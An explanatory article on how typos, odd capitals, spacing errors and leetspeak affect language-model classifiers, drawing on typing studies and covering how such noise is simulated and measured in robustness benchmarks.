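# Typos, case changes, whitespace errors and leetspeak as a test of language model reliability

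## The two tasks and the idea of noise that should not change the answer

Noise testing measures how well a language model handles untidy text. A researcher takes inputs with known correct answers, adds small flaws such as typos, odd capitals, stray spaces or digits in place of letters (leetspeak), and runs the model on both the clean and the flawed versions. If the flaws do not change the correct answer, the model's answer should stay the same. Researchers often run these tests on two tasks, sentiment classification and paraphrase classification. The models tested range from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to the large language models of 2026.

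### Sentiment and paraphrase classification

A sentiment classifier decides whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, sometimes with "neutral" as a third option. For "A warm, funny film that I would happily watch again", the correct answer, or label, is "positive".

A paraphrase classifier decides whether two texts mean the same thing. The best-known test material comes from Quora, a question-and-answer website where users often post a question that somebody has already asked in other words. In *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*, Joshua New gives the example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question that begins "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python", a pair labeled "duplicate". Hugging Face, a platform that hosts the data, defines the task as deciding whether the questions are paraphrases, so "duplicate" and "paraphrase"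 mean the same thing here.

Five datasets recur in the noise literature. Four belong to *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine English tasks by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), and the sizes below come from their paper. The fifth is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which most researchers call IMDB.

| Dataset | Texts | Correct answer | Training / test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Sentences from movie reviews | Positive or negative | 67,000 / 1,800 |
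| IMDB | Highly polar movie reviews | Positive or negative | 25,000 / 25,000 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Pairs of questions from Quora | Duplicate or not (63% are not) | 364,000 / 391,000 |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Pairs of sentences from online news | Paraphrase or not (68% are) | 3,700 / 1,700 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | Pairs of sentences from headlines, captions and other sources | A similarity score of up to 5 | 7,000 / 1,400 |

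Unlike the other datasets, STS-B has answers on a scale, so noise shifts the model's scores rather than flipping a label. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank also has a five-way version, with labels from "very negative" to "very positive". Results on that version are not comparable with results on SST-2.

Both tasks depend on the gist of a text, so they suit noise tests. "A warm, fnuny film" is still praise, and somebody who wants to "leran Python" is still asking the same question. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) showed 20 people lightly altered texts next to the originals. On average, the participants judged that 94% of the altered texts were understandable and kept their meaning.

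In other tasks, a typo can change the correct answer. GLUE also contains CoLA, where the label says whether a string of words is a grammatical English sentence, so changing "She sings well" to "She sing well" changes the correct label. One letter can turn a customer's name into another customer's name, and one missing bracket can stop a computer program from running. In a spelling exercise, the typo is what is being tested. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), adds authorship analysis, where a misspelling is evidence about who wrote the text. For example, writing "de" for "the" is typical of native Spanish speakers.

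Typos can also change the correct sentiment or paraphrase label. One wrong letter turns "not dull" into "now dull", and a lost zero turns a question about eating after 10pm into one about eating after 1pm. Such changes are rare, but a test that keeps the original labels in these cases will count some correct answers as errors.

### Fine-tuned classifiers, large language models and tokenizers

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of a language from a large amount of text. BERT, for example, was pretrained to predict hidden words and judge whether one sentence followed another. A developer then trains the network further on labelled examples of one task, say the 67,000 sentences of SST-2, until it assigns a probability to each possible label. The resulting classifier performs only that task. If the labelled examples were all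 clean, a misspelt review at test time is unlike any of them.

A large language model (LLM) also begins with pretraining, but it generates text, and the user states the task in a written prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by the review. Most LLMs have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each with a written instruction. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, note that this helps a model generalize to related tasks. Because an LLM's output is free text, the tester has to convert it into a label. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, for example, use tasks where the first piece of text the model generates determines the answer. With an LLM, noise can appear in the instruction as well as in the text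 to classify, whereas a fine-tuned classifier has no instruction.

Most models of either type receive text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them and passes them to the model as numbers. Byte pair encoding, a common method for building the vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur side by side into new tokens. Frequent words therefore end up as one token, while rare strings stay in several pieces.

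A typo turns a frequent word into a rare string. A tokenizer that keeps "noise" whole may well split "nosie" into two or three fragments, none of which has much to do with noise. The model then receives a different sequence of numbers, even though a human reader sees only two swapped letters. Peters and Martins measured this effect as the average number of pieces per English word. With keyboard typos, the average rose from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and from 1.25 to 2.71 for a small English-to-French translation model. Even deleting a letter made the token sequence longer, although it shortened the text. Models that work directly on characters or bytes avoid most of this disruption, but they are much slower, and the evidence that they are more robust is mixed.

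### What makes noise non-adversarial

A perturbation is a rule that changes a text, such as swapping two neighbouring letters. The resulting noise is non-adversarial if the correct label stays the same, a person could plausibly have written the changed text, and nobody used the tested model to choose the change.

The test is fair only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, because changing the answer is not an error when the correct answer has changed. Whether the label stays the same depends on the task as much as on the edit, as the grammar example shows.

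Researchers apply the plausibility condition more loosely. Some include completely scrambled words, such as "iones" for "noise", as an extreme case, although nobody types like that. Zhou and colleagues require only that the versions look equivalent to a human reader, and their text perturbations include invisible Unicode characters and markup as well as keyboard typos. People rarely type invisible characters by accident, but they do paste them in. Plausible noise can also be deliberate, since some people write "cl0sed" with a zero on purpose and models receive such text in practice.

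Ordinary noise differs from an attack in that nobody consulted the model to choose the edits. The typo in "Should I leran Python or Java first?" is non-adversarial if a random number generator picked the letters to swap, but adversarial if a program tried every possible swap and kept this one because it changed the model's answer. The sentence alone doesn't show which happened. Moradi and Samwald point out that earlier researchers had already used almost all of the character edits they use in attacks. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) isolates the effect of selection by comparing edits chosen by an attack method with random replacements at the same positions.

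People can run this search by hand, as when a spammer tries one spelling after another until a message gets past the filter. The same leetspeak can therefore be ordinary noise or the result of a search, depending on whether the writer chose it by testing it against the model.

Papers differ in how they label noise. Some earlier ones call any harmful noise "adversarial", regardless of how it was chosen. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) prefers the term "naturally-occurring, non-malicious" variation, which emphasizes the writer's intent. The method of selection is a better criterion for a test, because a researcher can state it exactly but usually can't determine intent from the text.

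### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy on clean text is the share of correct answers on a test set without added errors. Fine-tuned classifiers already scored well by 2020. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa and reached 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2, and 91.1% and 91.3% on Quora Question Pairs. They argue that such figures often overestimate real performance because the test examples share the biases of the training data.

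Robustness differs from accuracy. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when a change to the input preserves the correct label, but a robust model can still be useless. On MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, a program that always answers "paraphrase" would be right about 68% of the time, and no typo could change its answer. Real models show this to a lesser degree. Ackerman and colleagues put factual questions to several LLMs with and without changes such as typos, odd capitals and rewordings. Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% correctly in both conditions. Mixtral-Instruct was less robust, dropping from 39% to 36%, but it was still right almost three times as often.

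High clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on identifying the purpose of a user's request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy, 71.8%, yet typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That ratio comes from a single random draw of typos on 500 requests, so its exact value deserves little weight, but the gap is large for two closely related models.

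Moradi and Samwald use "robustness" and "reliability" interchangeably for the ability to perform consistently well when a change to the input should not matter and to give a new answer when it should. Separating the two terms is useful because reliability is broader, requiring correct answers as well as stable ones. A model that is stable only because it ignores small edits is not reliable, since it would miss the difference between "not dull" and "now dull".

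### From translation to large language models

For a long time, few researchers worried about noise. Sperduti and Moreo explain that most text on the early web was fairly well edited. They also describe a 2007 experiment in which errors in up to 40% of the words did less damage than expected to programs that sorted documents by topic. A long document contains many clues to its topic, so losing some of them has little effect.

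Machine translation has no such surplus, and it was there that the problem became hard to ignore. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems on transcripts of TED talks, translating French, German and Czech into English. They made synthetic noise in four ways:

- swapping two adjacent letters inside each word of four letters or more
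- shuffling all letters except the first and last
- shuffling all letters
- replacing one letter per word with a neighbour on the keyboard

They also collected real errors from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing. If a word in the talks had a recorded misspelling, they replaced the word with it, which changed 40 to 50% of the words.

Their French system's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, fell from 42.5 on clean text to 10.5 with swaps, 8.3 with keyboard typos and 17.4 with the real errors. A German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled passage that all three systems failed to translate. One reader and one passage is thin evidence, but it fits the psychological studies they cite, one of which found that jumbled letters slowed reading by only 11%. The noise was far heavier than in ordinary writing, with an error in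 nearly every longer word, although smaller amounts already reduced translation quality substantially.

Neither spell checking nor training on noisy text was enough. Google Translate scored 43.3 on the clean French text and 16.7 on the version with real errors, and running a spell checker first raised the lower score only to 21.4. Training on noisy text worked well against the same kind of noise but poorly against other kinds. A French system trained on swaps scored 42.6 on swaps and 4.9 on keyboard typos. Training on a mixture of noise gave the best average but somewhat lower scores on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk called their noise "adversarial examples", but they chose it without looking at any model's responses. By the definition above, it was non-adversarial, except for the scrambles that no person would type.

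Their results are now out of date. When Peters and Martins repeated the exercise with newer systems, a conventional English-to-French model lost the equivalent of 71 points on COMET, another translation score, if every word contained a swap. GPT-3.5 lost about 4.5, though the two were only a point apart on clean text. It is less clear why the newer systems hold up. Size and training on many languages do not seem to fully explain it, since one multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters lost nearly as much as the small conventional ones.

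In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that applied the idea to classification more systematically. They borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where a tester checks what a program does without examining its internals. One type of test, the invariance test, applies a label-preserving perturbation and passes if the prediction stays the same. It also works on unlabelled text. Typos were one of many things CheckList tested, along with negation and changes of name.

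A year later, Moradi and Samwald devoted a whole paper to noise. They tested four models on five tasks, including sentiment analysis and sentence similarity, using seven character-level and seven word-level perturbations. They presented their work as the first to report results for a comprehensive set of non-adversarial perturbations.

Since 2024, much of the research has focused on LLMs. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven of them on changes of case, extra spaces, typos and paraphrases. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduced a typo generator based on the keyboard layouts of different languages, because most earlier work had covered only English. Sperduti and Moreo observe that new methods for countering misspellings have become scarce over the same period, probably because experiments on LLMs are expensive. Zhou and colleagues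 are an exception. They found that random perturbations can shift a model's internal values systematically in one direction, and that subtracting an estimate of this shift can recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining the whole model.

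## Why real text contains typos, odd capitals, stray spaces and leetspeak

The flaws that researchers add to test inputs imitate those in real text. People mistype words, don't know how to spell them, or change the spelling on purpose, and software misreads scanned pages. Each cause affects different letters and occurs at a different rate, so knowing the causes helps in judging how realistic a noise test is.

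### Slips of the finger and words the writer cannot spell

Kukich's survey of spelling correction, *Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (1992), separates typographic errors from cognitive ones. A typographic error is a slip of the finger by a writer who knows the spelling, such as "teh" for "the", while a cognitive error comes from not knowing the spelling, such as "nacherly" for "naturally". Readers often can't tell the cause from the word alone. "Recieve" may come from someone who never learned the spelling or from a fast typist who hit two keys in the wrong order.

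Typing slips depend on keyboard layout and finger timing. Kukich describes a 1983 experiment in which six expert and eight novice typists copied magazine articles. When they typed one letter in place of another, the two keys were neighbours 58% of the time. The novices mostly hit the wrong key, while the experts mostly hit two neighbouring keys at once, which adds a letter. Poor timing can also swap letters or put a letter in too early. *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* (Baba and Suzuki, 2012) gives the example of "puclic" for "public", where the typist typed the final "c" too soon.

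Writers who don't know a word's spelling tend to spell it by sound. They drop silent letters ("tecniques"), write a single consonant instead of a double one, or spell the whole word phonetically, which can change several letters at once. Unfamiliar names are especially hard. In one experiment in Kukich's survey, ten Dutch speakers wrote down 123 surnames from a recording, and 38% of their spellings were wrong but matched the sound. Spelling by sound can also produce a different word, such as "their" for "there". In a collection of 925 high school essays, 44% of the spelling errors involved words that sound alike.

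### How often people mistype

The largest measurements come from two online typing tests with nearly the same design. Volunteers copied 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could, and could correct their mistakes. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) covers 168,960 people, nearly all on desktop or laptop keyboards. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) covers 37,370 people on phones and other mobile devices.

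Both teams counted how many characters they would have to add, delete or replace to restore the original sentence, and divided this by the sentence's length. On average, people left errors in 1.17% of characters on keyboards and 2.34% on mobile devices. At six characters per word, including the space after it, that is about one error every 14 words on a keyboard and one every 7 on a mobile device. The slowest tenth of the keyboard typists left two and a half times as many errors as the fastest tenth.

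People make more errors than these figures show, because they fix most of them while typing. On keyboards, 6.3% of all key presses were Backspace or Delete. Dhakal and colleagues also examined 783 typists in detail and found about 3.1 errors per 100 characters, including those the typists later corrected. In the full sample, 1.17% remained, which suggests that a little over a third of errors survive. Rodriguez and Diaz (2007), in *Word Processing in Spanish Using an English Keyboard*, also found that about one third survived, in a different setting.

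Phone users corrected less, with 1.89 backspaces per sentence against 2.29 on keyboards. Palin and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes more effort on a touchscreen. People who relied on autocorrection left errors in about 2.4% of characters, about the same as the 2.3% left by people who used no typing aid, but they typed faster, at 43 words per minute against 35. They may have accepted more errors in exchange for speed, but we can't tell from a comparison between different people.

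These rates probably understate the noise in ordinary messages. The volunteers came from a website for people who want to test or improve their typing, and most were young. They were also copying correct text, so they rarely had to know how to spell a word. People writing a review or a question from scratch make the same slips and also misspell words.

### Which errors stay in the text

A model receives only the errors that the writer missed or didn't bother to fix. To find out which errors writers catch, Baba and Suzuki paid online workers to write about pictures and recorded every key press. They compared 44,104 English errors that the workers had corrected with 10,608 common misspellings from Wikipedia and another public list.

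The workers mostly corrected wrong letters, and they caught errors at the beginning and end of a word more often than errors in the middle. The common misspellings were more often missing a letter, especially from a double letter, as in "tomorow". They also often had a wrong vowel, as in "visable", which is harder to spot than a wrong consonant, as in "eazy".

The comparison has a weakness, because the public lists collect well-known misspellings rather than errors that the same workers overlooked. Part of the difference must come from people who don't know the spelling. Palin and colleagues studied the errors that phone users left uncorrected, and wrong letters were still the largest group at 56%, followed by missing letters at 33% and extra letters at 11%.

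Essay writers also leave out letters more often than they add extra ones. Flor and Futagi (2013) examined 21,059 misspellings in essays from two English-language exams, the GRE and TOEFL. About half had as many letters as the correct word, 38% were too short and 13% were too long. A noise test that adds letters as often as it deletes them is therefore somewhat unlike real writing.

### What collections of spelling errors show

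Before large typing studies existed, researchers collected misspellings from finished texts. The share of misspelt words varies enormously with the kind of text, as these figures from Kukich's survey show:

| Kind of text | Words with errors | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| News agency reports | 0.05% | Lower-case words that a spell checker rejected |
| Scientific databases | 0.2% | Only errors that are not real words |
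| Handwritten essays by Cambridge applicants | 1.5% | All |
| Handwritten high school essays | 2.5% | All |
| Typed conversations between deaf users of text telephones | 5–6% | Only errors that are not real words |

These figures date from 1992 or earlier, and spell checkers have since removed many errors from edited text. But the contrast between edited text and live conversation is still useful, because people write to chatbots much as they write to each other.

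The best-known finding is that most misspelt words are only one edit away from the correct word, where an edit means adding, deleting or replacing one letter, or swapping two neighbours. In 1964, the computer scientist Fred Damerau found that this was true of about 80% of misspelt words. The share was 94% in the scientific databases but only 69% in the high school essays, probably because slips usually affect one letter, while a writer who is guessing may get several wrong. *Spellcheckers* similarly notes that correction programs that try every single-letter change work well for mistyped words but less well for misspellings.

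Errors in the first letter of a word are less common, though their share varies by source. They made up 3.3% of the errors in the scientific databases and 7% in the high school essays, but 15% in one collection of text telephone conversations. A test that never changes the first letter therefore imitates edited writing reasonably well, but not hurried chat.

Many errors produce another real word. In the high school essays, 40% did, including "he" for "her" and "arrive" for "arrived". A spell checker that looks at one word at a time cannot detect these errors, which are also the most likely to change what a sentence means.

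Some writers make far more errors than others. In *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, Flor, Futagi and colleagues studied 3,000 essays by native and non-native speakers and found that misspellings were rarer in higher-scoring essays. A classifier that does badly on misspelt text will therefore disadvantage weaker writers most.

Noise tests have often ignored such measurements. Náplava, Popel and colleagues observe in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) that researchers had set the amount and type of artificial noise arbitrarily, and they propose deriving both from collections of corrected writing. Tests can be much noisier than real writing. The share of misspelled words in Belinkov and Bisk's translation test, for example, was roughly eight times that in the text telephone conversations.

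### Missing and extra spaces

People miss the space bar much more often than they hit it by accident. In 40,000 words of text telephone conversations, Kukich found that 13% of the errors ran words together, as in "ofthe", and 2% split a word, as in "sp ent". Many of the errors involve short, frequent words such as "of" and "the". Like other typos, spacing errors can produce real words. "Forgot" can become "for got", and "in form" looks correct even if the writer meant "inform".

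Other stray spaces come from software. A PDF file records where each character sits on the page, but often not where words end. A program that copies the text then has to infer the spaces from the gaps between letters, so tight print can lose spaces and widely spaced headings can turn into "R E S U L T S". Copied text may also keep the page's line breaks, even in the middle of a sentence. A word hyphenated at the end of a line may become "infor- mation".

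Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into characters, makes different errors from people typing. According to Kukich, OCR systems split words more often than they join them. They confuse letters with similar shapes, such as "D" and "O", rather than letters that are close together on a keyboard, and they can read one letter as several. In the early 1990s, they got 7 to 16% of words wrong in everyday use. Modern systems do much better on clean print, but old scans and photographs of receipts still produce such errors.

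### Capitals

Odd capitals can be accidental or deliberate. *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing* (Al Sharou, Li and Specia, 2021) classifies both as noise. Its examples include "SUre", "john" for a person's name, and "NOTED!", where the capitals add emphasis. Holding the Shift key a moment too long produces "SUre", and hitting Caps Lock instead of the neighbouring "A" key may put a whole line in capitals.

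Leaving out capitals saves effort, since each capital normally takes an extra key press. Phones capitalize the first word of a sentence automatically, but they miss some names, and many people turn the feature off because they prefer the look of lower case. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that asks for a first name. Users may answer "john", "John" or "JOHN", and the bot should treat all three alike.

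Few measured rates exist for these habits, partly because researchers often discard case before counting. Baba and Suzuki, for example, converted all their data to lower case, and the news agency figure in the table above leaves out every word with a capital letter.

### Japanese and Chinese input, and accented letters

Japanese and Chinese have thousands of characters, far too many for a keyboard. Most people type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor offers matching characters. This extra step creates errors that don't exist in English. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, describe several of them:

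- The writer picks the wrong word among several with the same sound. "Sanka" can mean "participation" or "oxidation", depending on the characters.
- A small slip spreads. If the writer types "sanak" instead of "sanka", the program converts the wrong letters and produces a meaningless string.
- The writer forgets to switch the editor off before typing an English word, so "minecraft" turns into a mixture of Japanese and Roman characters.
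- Roman letters appear in a wide form designed to line up with Japanese characters. "ＡＩ" looks almost like "AI" to a reader, but a computer stores the letters as different characters.

Some of these errors are more likely than others to change the correct label. Wide letters don't change the meaning, but a correctly spelled word that sounds the same as the intended one can change what a question is about.

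Baba and Suzuki examined 4,808 corrected errors by Japanese typists. English typists mostly swapped adjacent letters, but Japanese typists also often swapped letters two positions apart, as in "kotoro" for "tokoro", which suggests that they type in syllables. Chinese writers who use pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Roman letters, face similar problems when converting it to characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima mention a separate benchmark, READIN, that covers these problems.

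Typing on a keyboard designed for another language causes errors in European languages too. In Rodriguez and Diaz's study, many errors involved letters such as "á" and "ñ", which English keyboards lack. Leaving out an accent can turn one word into another, as when the Spanish "papá" ("dad") becomes "papa" ("potato").

### Leetspeak and disguised words

Leetspeak, which uses substitutions such as "3" for "E" or "0" for "O", developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, early online forums that people reached by telephone line. "Leet" is short for "elite", a status that gave trusted users access to restricted parts of a board. Online gamers later adopted leetspeak and spread words such as "n00b", an insult for a beginner.

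People used leetspeak partly for fun and partly to show that they belonged. Sperduti and Moreo note that sociolinguists prefer to call such spellings "variations", because "misspelling" implies that the writer failed to find the right form. Sperduti and Moreo list group identity, regional dialect and avoiding censorship among the reasons people vary spellings.

Digits appear inside words for reasons other than leetspeak. In "l8r" for "later", the digit stands for a sound. People who write Arabic in Roman letters use "7" for an "h" sound that the Roman alphabet lacks, so for them the digit is ordinary spelling. Krone and colleagues point out that "Bo0k" may be a typo, since "0" and "O" are close together on a keyboard.

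Disguised spellings also help writers get past filters that block certain words. A simple filter looks for exact matches, so a small change can defeat it while readers still understand the word. The motive isn't always hostile. Writers may put an asterisk in a swear word to be polite, and people who discuss violence or illness may disguise a word so that a platform doesn't hide their post.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) sorted altered spellings that people had written on social media into five types: repeated letters, missing letters, symbols or digits in place of letters, mixed capitals, and capitals that spell out a second word inside the first. They inserted these spellings into public comments and asked crowd workers to compare each result with the clean version. After removing sentences where workers had failed to find the altered word, they found that workers had accepted 1,339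 of the remaining 1,707 (78%) as good examples.

The workers accepted 89% of the sentences in which capitals spelled out a second word inside another, a kind of wordplay that is hard to automate. They rejected more than 30% of the sentences with missing letters or with symbols. A spelling taken from real text can therefore confuse readers in another sentence, so anyone who uses one in a test should check that readers still understand the text.

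Leetspeak is a borderline case of non-adversarial noise. Writers change the word deliberately, sometimes to defeat a filter, but they usually copy a spelling they have seen elsewhere rather than tailor one to a particular model. *NoisyHate* also falls between adversarial and non-adversarial noise. People invented the spellings without access to the models in the test, but Ye and colleagues altered the word in each comment that mattered most to a BERT classifier's prediction.

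### Noise in two deployed systems

Some of the first studies of BERT and typos came from work on a recruitment service. In *Noisy Text Data* (2021), Bagla, Kumar and colleagues describe a system that screened applicants for blue-collar jobs through WhatsApp conversations. Many applicants had not finished college, and they answered on small phone keyboards, so their messages contained misspellings and typing errors. Mistakes by the system could affect an applicant's chance of getting a job.

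The experiments only partly matched this setting. Like a 2020 study of BERT, they used public datasets such as IMDB and SST-2 and replaced 5 to 25% of characters with their keyboard neighbours. Even the lowest noise level is about twice the average error rate that Palin and colleagues measured on phones. Job applicants may well make more errors than visitors to a typing website, but 25% would mean one or two wrong letters in every word. The method also doesn't include dropped letters or phonetic spellings, which people who struggle with spelling are likely to produce. Bagla and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for frequent misspellings alone.

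Krone and colleagues at Amazon studied a wider range of noise in the input to goal-oriented dialogue systems, which help a user complete a task such as booking a flight. These systems have to identify what the user wants and pick out details such as the city and the date. In live conversations with these systems, the researchers identified six common kinds of variation: misspellings, changes of case, abbreviations, different forms of a word, synonyms and paraphrases.

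The misspellings came from a public collection of real errors and were applied to 15% of the words. That is still two to three times the rate in the text telephone conversations, but the individual errors are realistic. Trained staff rewrote the requests by hand for the four kinds of variation other than misspellings and case. The list also shows that typos are only a small part of real variation. A user who writes "2 nyc" has made no mistake, but a system trained on "to New York City" may not recognize the destination.

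### Harmful noise and noise that carries meaning

Al Sharou and colleagues argue that researchers should not remove all unusual text. They call noise harmful if it obscures the meaning, makes a system perform worse or serves no purpose, and useful if it carries information that the task needs. The same feature can therefore be harmful in one task and useful in another.

In sentiment classification, repeated letters are often useful. Someone who writes "sooo good" is more enthusiastic than someone who writes "so good", and a spell checker that shortens the word deletes that information. Repeated question marks, emojis and words in capitals can also express feeling. Converting "GREAT, it broke again" to lower case removes a hint that the writer is being sarcastic.

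In paraphrase classification, the extra letters usually don't change the correct label, since "Why is pizza sooo good?" means the same as "Why is pizza so good?" In sentiment classification, "sooo good" is still "positive" if the only other label is "negative", but on a five-point scale the correct label may change from "positive" to "very positive".

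## Typos: how they are simulated and what they do to a model's input

Collecting misspelt text and labelling it by hand is slow, so most researchers take clean text that already has labels and add typos with a program. The program applies a few simple rules to randomly chosen words. Details such as whether to count edits per text or per word have a large effect on how hard the test is.

### The edit rules

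Moradi and Samwald use six rules for typos and misspellings, which cover nearly everything in the later literature. The examples are theirs.

| Edit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add a random letter inside the word | first → firsdt |
| Deletion | Remove a letter | discovered → discovred |
| Replacement | Replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | Minister → Monister |
| Swap | Exchange two adjacent letters | language → lnaguage |
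| Repetition | Double a letter | hearts → heartts |
| Common misspelling | Look the word up in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings and use the wrong form | fluorescent → florescent |

The first five rules work on any word. The last works only on words in the list, but it produces errors people really make, including phonetic misspellings that change several letters at once.

Most generators restrict where an edit can go. Moradi and Samwald insert and delete letters only in words of at least three letters, because a single edit changes a large part of a short word and often produces a different word. Swapping the letters of "no", for example, gives "on". They also never delete the first or last letter. Sperduti and Moreo note that people accurately read words with scrambled inner letters, so leaving the outer letters intact keeps a text readable. Real typos also affect the first letter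 less often than the others. A generator that leaves both outer letters alone can swap letters only in words of four or more letters, since a three-letter word has just one inner letter.

These limits prevent some changes of meaning, such as "not" becoming "now", but a replacement can still turn "love" into "live" because "o" and "i" are neighbours on the keyboard.

### A random typo generator

A basic generator needs only a few steps:

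1. Set the number of edits, either as a fixed number per text or as a share of the words.
2. Draw a random word from those that are long enough.
3. Draw an operation, such as a swap.
4. Draw a position among the inner letters and apply the operation there.
5. If the word hasn't changed, draw again. Swapping the two "l"s in "excellent", for instance, has no effect.
6. Repeat until the text contains the planned number of edits.

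For the review "A warm, funny film that I would happily watch again", the program might randomly draw the word "funny", a swap as the type of error, and the second letter as its position. The result is "A warm, fnuny film that I would happily watch again". Recording the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, lets other researchers produce the same typos.

The first step matters most. The table compares three settings on a 10-word tweet and a 200-word review, assuming five letters per word.

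| Noise level | 10-word tweet | 200-word review |
|---|---|---|
| One edit per text | 1 edit, 10% of words | 1 edit, 0.5% of words |
| One edit in 10% of words | 1 edit | 20 edits |
| 5% of letters | 2 or 3 edits, about 23% of words | 50 edits, about 23% of words |

If a test makes one random edit per text, the chance of hitting a particular word, such as one that expresses an opinion, is 1 in 10 for a 10-word tweet and 1 in 200 for a 200-word review. The review probably also contains other opinion words that point the same way. A model can therefore look very robust on long reviews because the test hardly changed them. Editing a fixed share of the words instead changes short and long texts in the same proportion.

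Changing a small share of letters can put errors in a much larger share of words. In *Noisy Text Data: Achilles' Heel of BERT*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) replaced a fixed percentage of characters with keyboard neighbours, so that "d" could become "e", "s", "x", "c", "f" or "r". At their 20% level, about two thirds of five-letter words contain at least one error.

### Generators based on keyboards and real errors

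The basic generator treats all words and positions alike, which people don't. MulTypo, the generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, keeps the same approach but adds what is known about typing:

- The chance of drawing a word grows with the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.
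- Positions later in the word are more likely than early ones.
- A replacement uses a neighbouring key on the keyboard of the language in question.
- A swap involves two letters that a ten-finger typist types with different hands, because such swaps come from poor timing between the hands.
- After a word receives a typo, its chance of being drawn again halves.

MulTypo swaps neighboring letters only when different hands type them. "The" can become "hte", since the left hand types "t" and the right hand types "h", but "funny" can't become "fnuny", because the right hand types both "u" and "n". MulTypo also skips digits and number words, since changing them could change the correct answer. It models only physical keyboards, so it doesn't simulate phone typing or autocorrection.

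KaziText, by Náplava and colleagues, models its errors on real ones instead of on the keyboard layout. It counts how often each kind of error occurs in collections of writing where people have marked and corrected every mistake. The kinds include wrong letters, capitals, accents, spaces, punctuation, word endings and word order. The counts for one group of writers, such as native students or second-language learners, form a profile that the program can apply to any clean text. KaziText also records how much the error rate varies from sentence to sentence, so it leaves some sentences almost clean and puts many errors in others. The basic generator spreads its errors more evenly.

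Error rates in the profiles vary widely between groups of writers. In the English collections, 4.7% of tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) needed correction in native students' essays, compared with 6.6 to 11.7% in learners' writing. The Czech figures were 15.6% for web discussions and 22.1% for learners' essays. All these figures include grammar and punctuation mistakes, so the share of misspelt words is lower. A researcher can scale a profile up or down, or switch off every kind of error except spelling.

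The third source is errors collected from people, for example from Wikipedia's edit history, where one user misspells a word and another corrects it. Researchers usually insert these misspellings into other, clean sentences. Sperduti and Moreo call the result "hybrid" and reserve "natural" for misspellings left where the writer made them. The distinction is useful because a hybrid error is one that people make, but it may not appear where they would make it. People misspell "fluorescent" more often than "light", and a writer who misspells one word is likely to misspell others nearby.

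### Whether synthetic typos predict the effect of real ones

Readers usually find simulated typos more natural when the simulation takes the keyboard into account. In a test of MulTypo, at least 15 people per language saw 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 15 with random edits that ignored the keyboard. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo's sentences were rated significantly more natural in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic.

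Generated typos that look natural may not affect a model the way real ones do, so the developers also compared both generators with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 in four languages. The table shows scores for three of the five tasks when 10% and 70% of the words contained errors. Inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is fairly close to paraphrase classification.

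| Source of errors | Inference (10% / 70%) | Reading comprehension (10% / 70%) | School mathematics (10% / 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 56.3 / 40.7 | 74.8 / 56.2 | 46.9 / 12.0 |
| Wikipedia errors | 57.7 / 38.8 | 73.1 / 52.7 | 53.3 / 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 / 43.2 | 76.6 / 61.9 | 53.8 / 38.8 |

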